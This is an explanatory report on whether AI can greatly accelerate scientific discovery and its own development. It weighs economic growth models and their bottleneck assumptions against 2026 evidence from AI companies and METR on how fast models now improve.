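| 90 percent | 225 times | 18 times |
| All | no limit | 36 times |

In the last column, a laboratory with no human researchers speeds up at most 36-fold, because it still has to pay for equipment and materials. If those costs were half the total budget, the limit would be fourfold. Pure mathematics has almost no such costs. Jones therefore expects superintelligent AI to speed up mathematics and software enormously, but drug development and particle physics perhaps only modestly.

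These limits apply to a fixed budget, so a field that attracted more money could go faster. They also describe the initial speed-up, which would shrink as ideas got harder to find. A modest speed-up can matter a great deal in the long run, even if it is too slow to count as an intelligence explosion. A factor of 1.44 would raise productivity growth from 1.8 percent a year to about 2.6 percent, which would make people roughly 50 times as rich in 150 years as they are today.

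The value of −1 comes from a 2019 study by Ahmadpoor and Jones, who estimated θ in hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about −1. They compared teams of different people, not teams with different machines, so the study is only indirect evidence about AI. Jones adds that computers have long done some research tasks far better than people. Inverting a large matrix for a statistical analysis would take Jones a lifetime by hand and takes a computer a minute, yet economics has not sped up nearly as much. This is good evidence about tools that do one task, but weaker evidence about AI that could do most research tasks.

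Applied to chips, the model makes the hardware loop look weaker than Davidson and colleagues' estimate does. Suppose the 40 percent of inputs that are not human thinking are all equipment and materials that AI cannot improve. With θ at −1, unlimited free thinking would make chip research about six times as fast on the same budget. Davidson and colleagues' estimate has no such limit, because multiplying r by 60 percent amounts to setting σ at 1, where more thinking can always make up for a shortage of equipment. A sixfold speed-up would still shorten a two-year doubling in transistor counts to about four months, if factories could adopt the new designs that quickly.

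### Research sectors that feed one another

Jones takes the research budget as given. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a whole economy, in which budgets grow with output and progress in one sector makes research in other sectors more productive. For example, better software gives chip designers more artificial researchers, and better chips let more artificial researchers work on software. Both also raise economic output, which pays for more chips and research.

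In this model, growth becomes explosive (the growth rate itself keeps rising) if the technological and economic feedback together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, this condition means that each dollar the economy spends on running AI models must ultimately return more than a dollar of output.

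To apply the condition, they need only labour's share of income, how fast returns to research diminish in software and hardware, and the share of tasks that AI does in each sector. They took the rates of diminishing returns from Bloom and colleagues and from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. If AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, the long-run growth rate doubles when that share reaches 8 percent, and growth becomes explosive at 13 percent. Automation matters most in hardware research, because returns there have diminished much more slowly than elsewhere. Automating a task there moves the economy about ten times as far towards explosive growth as automating one in final goods production.

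In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, with infinite output, within six years.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that σ is 1 between the tasks AI does and the tasks people do. Suppose AI multiplies the work done on 13 percent of tasks by a billion, while people do as much as before on the rest. If σ is 1, total output rises about 15-fold, and more AI would raise it further. If σ is 0.5, output rises by only 15 percent, and more AI can't raise it further.

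Davidson, Halperin and colleagues consider such bottlenecks important and describe the six-year figure as a rough illustration that ignores them. They also show that growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how quickly AI will do so. The simulation also assumes that software research is fully automated, which no company has achieved. An economy only just above the threshold could take many decades to reach the singularity.

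Hardware growth depends on the economic feedback. The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to an estimate that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues cite, and heavy investment has driven much of that growth. Investment cannot outgrow the economy forever, so computing power could keep growing at this pace only if AI made the economy grow much faster or if chips became much cheaper.

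### The claim of a century's progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a broader forecast. They think AI will probably bring about a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten, starting soon after AI systems can collectively do as much research as people. A century of progress here means what the economy would achieve in a hundred years at its usual pace, with research effort growing 4 percent a year and productivity growing 1.25 percent. They use Charles Jones's growth model, with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4:

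- To make progress ten times as fast, research effort has to jump about 21.5-fold, because of the stepping-on-toes effect.
- To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort then has to grow 40 percent a year, or about 29-fold over the decade.
- The total increase is therefore about 620-fold.

In the conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and there is no software feedback loop, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. On these numbers, the forecast has a very large margin for error.

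The margin is much smaller if experiments are a bottleneck. MacAskill and Moorhouse give physical labour and equipment a weight of 30 percent, hold them fixed, and find that the initial jump in AI's thinking has to be only 3.7 times larger. But they too set σ at 1. If σ were 0.5, even unlimited thinking could raise research effort only 3.3-fold while the physical inputs stayed fixed, far short of the 21.5-fold jump their scenario requires.

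In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse test another kind of limit, which they credit to Trammell. In this scenario, researchers start with the work they can most easily divide, so each further increase in their numbers helps less, until almost everything has to wait for experiments that must happen in sequence. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even if ideas do not get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear under this assumption.

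Their main reply is that the physical inputs would not stay fixed and that researchers would use them far better. With so much AI labour available, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human work to choosing the most useful experiments and analysing the results. Simulations could replace some experiments, and robots could eventually run many of the others. This is plausible for fields with good simulations, such as parts of materials science, but less convincing for drug trials, where researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients.

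MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century's worth of advances even if medicine made no progress. Jones thinks the slow fields matter more than that. An economy needs many kinds of goods at once, so its growth depends more on the technologies that improve slowly than on those that improve quickly. Farming, for example, employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900, but it became so productive that it now accounts for less than 1 percent of the country's output. Further gains in farming therefore add little to the total.

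They disagree in the same way about AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have taken 80 years to produce what AlphaFold did in one year. Jones cites it as a huge gain on one task that has done little by itself to speed up drug design. Both can be right, since knowing a protein's shape is one of many steps in drug design.

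### Institutions and adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that experiments, institutions and adoption will set the pace, however capable AI becomes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the spread of a technology into four stages, which are new methods, products based on them, early adoption, and wider adaptation to the products. The two argue in a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that each stage has its own speed limits. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

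They expect AI to affect society slowly even if its capabilities keep rising rapidly, and they do not expect those capabilities to stall. They also doubt that recursive self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems lie outside the systems and cannot be removed by better technical design.

Medicine offers good examples of such obstacles. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has speculated that clinical trials might take a year once AI designs better drugs. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that this common view is flawed because a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of US regulators, who held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because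 the rules required them to announce the meeting at least 15 days in advance.

Part of the dispute arises because MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast when technologies will exist, while Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly concerned with when those technologies will change people's lives. People could invent a century's worth of technology in a decade and take much longer to use it.

Adoption matters less for a software intelligence explosion, because an AI company can use a better model in its own research without waiting for hospitals or airports to change. It matters more once the company needs hardware, because new factories and power stations need permits, and sales of AI to the rest of the economy help pay for chips. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger against a long explosion that depends on industry than against a short one inside an AI company.

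### Fields where a computer can check the answer

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day after several independent checks, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

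To develop a cancer drug, as Jones describes, researchers have to find a compound that disrupts the process behind the disease, is potent enough and has few side effects. AI can suggest candidates, but researchers still have to test them in cells, animals and people to find out which work.

The difference comes mainly from how much time and material a failed attempt uses. An AI system working on a proof can make thousands of wrong attempts, each using only some computing time. In a laboratory, each wrong attempt also uses up materials and equipment, and the result may take weeks or years. A hundredfold increase in promising ideas would therefore speed up mathematics much more than medicine.

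Engineers can simulate a new chip circuit on a computer and correct most mistakes before making it. But to learn whether a new manufacturing process works, they have to make chips and measure how many are faulty. AI should therefore speed up circuit design sooner than it speeds up manufacturing. The hardware loop, in which AI helps produce better chips for running AI, needs progress in both.

### Why more papers do not mean more discoveries

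The number of scientific papers is a poor measure of how much AI has sped up science. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), the preprint server arXiv reported that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. Its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". As a stopgap, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month from October, but total submissions still rose that month, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

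Kapoor and Narayanan (2025), in *Could AI slow science?*, call the gap between rising output and actual advances the "production-progress paradox", and they question the forecast of a century's progress in a decade. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes a study that found a similar pattern. Scientists who used AI published more papers, received more citations and won promotion sooner, but their papers tended to concentrate on a smaller set of popular questions. The study does not prove that AI caused either result, since it found only associations, and successful scientists may simply have been quicker to adopt AI.

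None of this shows that discovery has slowed, because in a count of papers, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts the same as a minor variation on earlier work. Submissions could double while discovery sped up a great deal or not at all.

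## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Counts of code have much the same weakness as counts of papers. AI companies publish figures for how much of their code AI writes, how many research tasks it completes and how productive their staff feel, and readers can easily mistake these figures for the rate at which AI is improving. At Anthropic in 2026, engineers merged at least eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and research staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive, but the company's models improved about twice as fast as before.

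When AI helps researchers write more code, AI progress speeds up by a smaller proportion. The extra code matters only if it completes useful tasks, and completing them saves less time than it seems to if people have to choose the tasks and check the results. Computing power and the growing difficulty of research then limit how much faster more productive researchers can improve the models.

### Code written by AI

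Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The share had passed 90 percent by September, according to a securities filing described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026). The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the filing gives a figure of more than 45 times for the third quarter. Anthropic's models did not start improving five times as fast that summer, even though code output per engineer rose more than fivefold.

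Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is work that people would never have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but the company would hardly have paid someone to spend four years on them, so they did not save four years of research.

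Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate researchers' productivity from the eightfold rise in code output. Suppose engineers spend half their time writing code and half on other work, and every piece of code requires a fixed amount of that other work. Even if AI made coding instant, engineers could then only double their output of code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that AI has sped up the other work too, or that engineers now write a lot of code they wouldn't have bothered to write before. If the second explanation is right, the rise is a poor guide to researchers' productivity.

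### Research tasks completed by AI

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overstate Claude's role. It also measures only Claude's share of the work, which could rise without speeding up research if people did less.

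For OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether agents had done what researchers asked and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But among the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half had needed someone to step in at least once.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimated that agents working without help completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that this rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only about 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models.

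At a 46 percent success rate, a researcher who had only tasks of this length and gave every one to an agent would still have to do 54 percent of them. By this rough calculation, the researcher would be at most 1.85 times as fast, even if checking the results took no time. Partial help with the remaining tasks would raise this limit. The success rate may have risen partly because researchers learned which tasks to hand over.

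### Whether AI can choose what to investigate

AI is strongest where someone else has set the goal and a computer can score the result. Before releasing each model, Anthropic asks it to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

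Agents have also done well with more freedom. Anthropic gave a team of them an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and scored them on the share of a performance gap they closed. Two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week, and the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

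Choosing good experiments matters most when computing power is scarce. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measure this skill with *TasteVal*, a set of eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designs the experiments, a fixed coding agent runs them, and the model draws the conclusions, so differences in programming skill should matter little. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the result held across a whole company, the same chips would support more than twice as much research, but eight tasks are a small sample for that conclusion.

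Models do worse at deciding what is worth building. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). High-level planning was still a very small fraction of what OpenAI's agents produced in August.

When Anthropic compared research decisions at 129 moments, Mythos Preview beat people 64 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it sounds, because Anthropic already knew that the researcher had taken a detour at each of those moments, and the judge was another copy of Claude. The improvement from 51 percent for a November 2025 model is stronger evidence, because both models faced the same kind of test.

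### Researchers' productivity

Most productivity figures come from asking people. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to them.

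Other evidence suggests smaller gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, and a 2025 trial by Becker and colleagues in which AI slowed experienced open-source developers. That trial used early-2025 tools, so it is better evidence of AI's effect at that time than of its effect now.

OpenAI tracks its researchers' use of agents, and by mid-August 2026 they were running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, and by the November report this had reached $2,400. These figures measure effort, so a night of agent work counts the same whether it succeeds or fails.

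The number of experiments per researcher who runs them also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had grown significantly too. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind all these figures because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' time.

### How fast the models improve

The most direct test of whether AI has sped up AI research is whether models are improving faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months. Leading models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

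The evidence that AI has sped up AI research is that time horizons are doubling faster, not that they are doubling at all. They were already doubling every seven months when people did nearly all of the research. Horizons that double every seven months grow a little over threefold a year, while those that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold. But AI research agents cannot explain all of the change, because Epoch AI's index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, when the best Claude model could manage software tasks of only about four minutes.

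METR looked for a more recent change inside one company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

- Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95 percent interval is 1.5 to 2.8.
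- Other ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9.
- The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.
- METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, though it does not rule out a factor of 1.3 or 3. If AI caused 80 percent of that increase, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. At double the pace, two years of progress take one year, which is still far from compressing years into months.

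Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. Much of it also had several plausible interpretations. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's July models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold.

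The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR also saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is some evidence against the tightest limits. But a bottleneck that capped research at ten times its old pace might not be visible at twice the old pace.

#### Google DeepMind's different result

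In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

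In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in the sense of AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). His remark differs from the October report, but both could be true if research was getting harder and AI's help only made up for it. The index would then rise steadily, though its rise would have slowed without AI. The October report is better evidence about the pace because it rests on measurements, and Kavukcuoglu gave no figure.

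### Whether the speed-up could sustain itself

A doubled pace could fade or keep rising. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index led to at least 15 percent more research. They estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent.

Scores on the index have risen by about the same number of points each time training compute doubled. The threshold comes from following the feedback loop once round:

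1. A company doubles its algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues assume that this improves a model as much as doubling its training compute, which is worth about 4.5 points.
2. If each point adds 15 percent to research effort, 4.5 points roughly double it.
3. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, by their estimates, so they set r at 1. Twice the effort is then just enough to make the next doubling take as long as the last.
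4. If the gain per point is larger than 15 percent, the next doubling comes sooner, and progress accelerates.

At 9 percent per point, doubling efficiency increases research effort by only about 50 percent, so progress would slow if hardware and staff stayed fixed. The models can still improve faster in the meantime because companies keep adding hardware and staff.

The 9 percent figure comes from spreading the fourfold productivity gain in Anthropic's staff poll over the 16 points Claude had gained since February 2025. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than tenfold.

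Both numbers change a lot under other reasonable assumptions. The table changes one assumption at a time and repeats the calculation.

| Assumption | Threshold per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year | 9% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| AI has made staff twice as productive | 15% | 4% |
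| AI has made staff 1.4 times as productive | 15% | 2% |
| Productivity rose 1.4-fold over the first 8 points, then to fourfold | 15% | 13% over the last 8 |

Published estimates of how fast training efficiency improves include sixfold and tenfold a year. With either estimate, the loop is already at or above the threshold if research effort grew only threefold a year. If effort grew faster, the threshold is higher. The last row shows how an average can hide a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

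Two simplifications may make acceleration look easier than it is. Quadrupling staff productivity doesn't necessarily quadruple the pace of research, because experiments still need computing power. And if better algorithms give their full benefit only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, doubling efficiency on fixed hardware is worth fewer than 4.5 points.

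Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the gain without asking staff. Older data suggest that one point on the index is equivalent to running 15 to 30 percent more AI labour. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the gain for research as a whole is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI. For research as a whole to gain 15 percent per point, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI. Nobody outside the companies knows the share. Cunningham and colleagues think it was still low, though OpenAI's spending on agents shows how quickly it can rise.

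In their note for METR, two of the paper's nine authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. Given these uncertainties, the gap between 9 and 15 percent is too small to show that self-sustaining acceleration has not begun. Tadepalli's simulation, which used different data, also gave a result close to the threshold.

### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI building better and better AI, with exponential growth in capabilities, until the process no longer needs people. That definition sets no minimum speed,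 so participants could expect an explosion without expecting years of progress in months.

In 25 interviews, only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas, and were more sceptical of explosive growth. Sixteen of the interviews included technical doubts about such growth. Computing power came up as a possible limit in eleven interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones.

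Company researchers have seen progress firsthand and watched earlier objections fail. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which also need to impress investors. Academics face pressure too, and one PhD student said that anyone who raises the subject in academia risks ridicule. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the sample is small and not random. It is better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

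Some participants named milestones to watch for. One wanted to see AI make researchers ten times as productive, which no company has reported. Another, at a leading AI company, suggested a time horizon of 40 hours, which was then perhaps five doublings away. Public models have since achieved most of those doublings in little more than a year, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

The experts and forecasters METR surveyed in August 2025 also thought a large acceleration was unlikely. Cunningham and colleagues report that experts gave a median 20 percent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave a median 8 percent chance.

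### How to tell faster discovery from other causes

A rising index doesn't show whether models are improving faster because researchers find better methods sooner, because companies have more computing power, or because the gains are concentrated on tasks that a computer can score.

Davidson proposes running new methods on the previous year's training budget, which would remove the effect of larger training runs. If the yearly gain still grew, better methods would be responsible. But a company might have found those methods sooner only because it had more compute for experiments, so it would also need to publish how much it used for them. We would learn more from OpenAI's record number of experiments per researcher if we also knew the number per chip.

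A randomised trial would give a clearer answer than existing surveys, which ask staff to imagine working without any AI, something fewer and fewer of them have done recently. A company could give some research teams each new model a few months before others, keep their computing budgets equal, and compare how many of their improvements reached the next model. Cunningham and colleagues call for a trial that measures how much additional capability raises productivity.

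If the gains are narrow, scores on checkable tasks should rise faster than performance on work that requires judgement. METR now tests both. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, which is evidence against the narrowest interpretation. But the models failed to design a useful evaluation, so they still have much room to improve. Narrow gains could still help AI speed up its own development if they were in the skills that AI research needs. Mathematics and software might then advance very quickly while messier fields changed little.

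The kind of improvement AI finds also matters. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of code that uses a chip at 50 percent of its capacity. AI could double the code's speed, but nothing could double it again on the same chip. If AI systems came up with a growing share of new model designs and training methods, that would be much stronger evidence that discovery itself had sped up.
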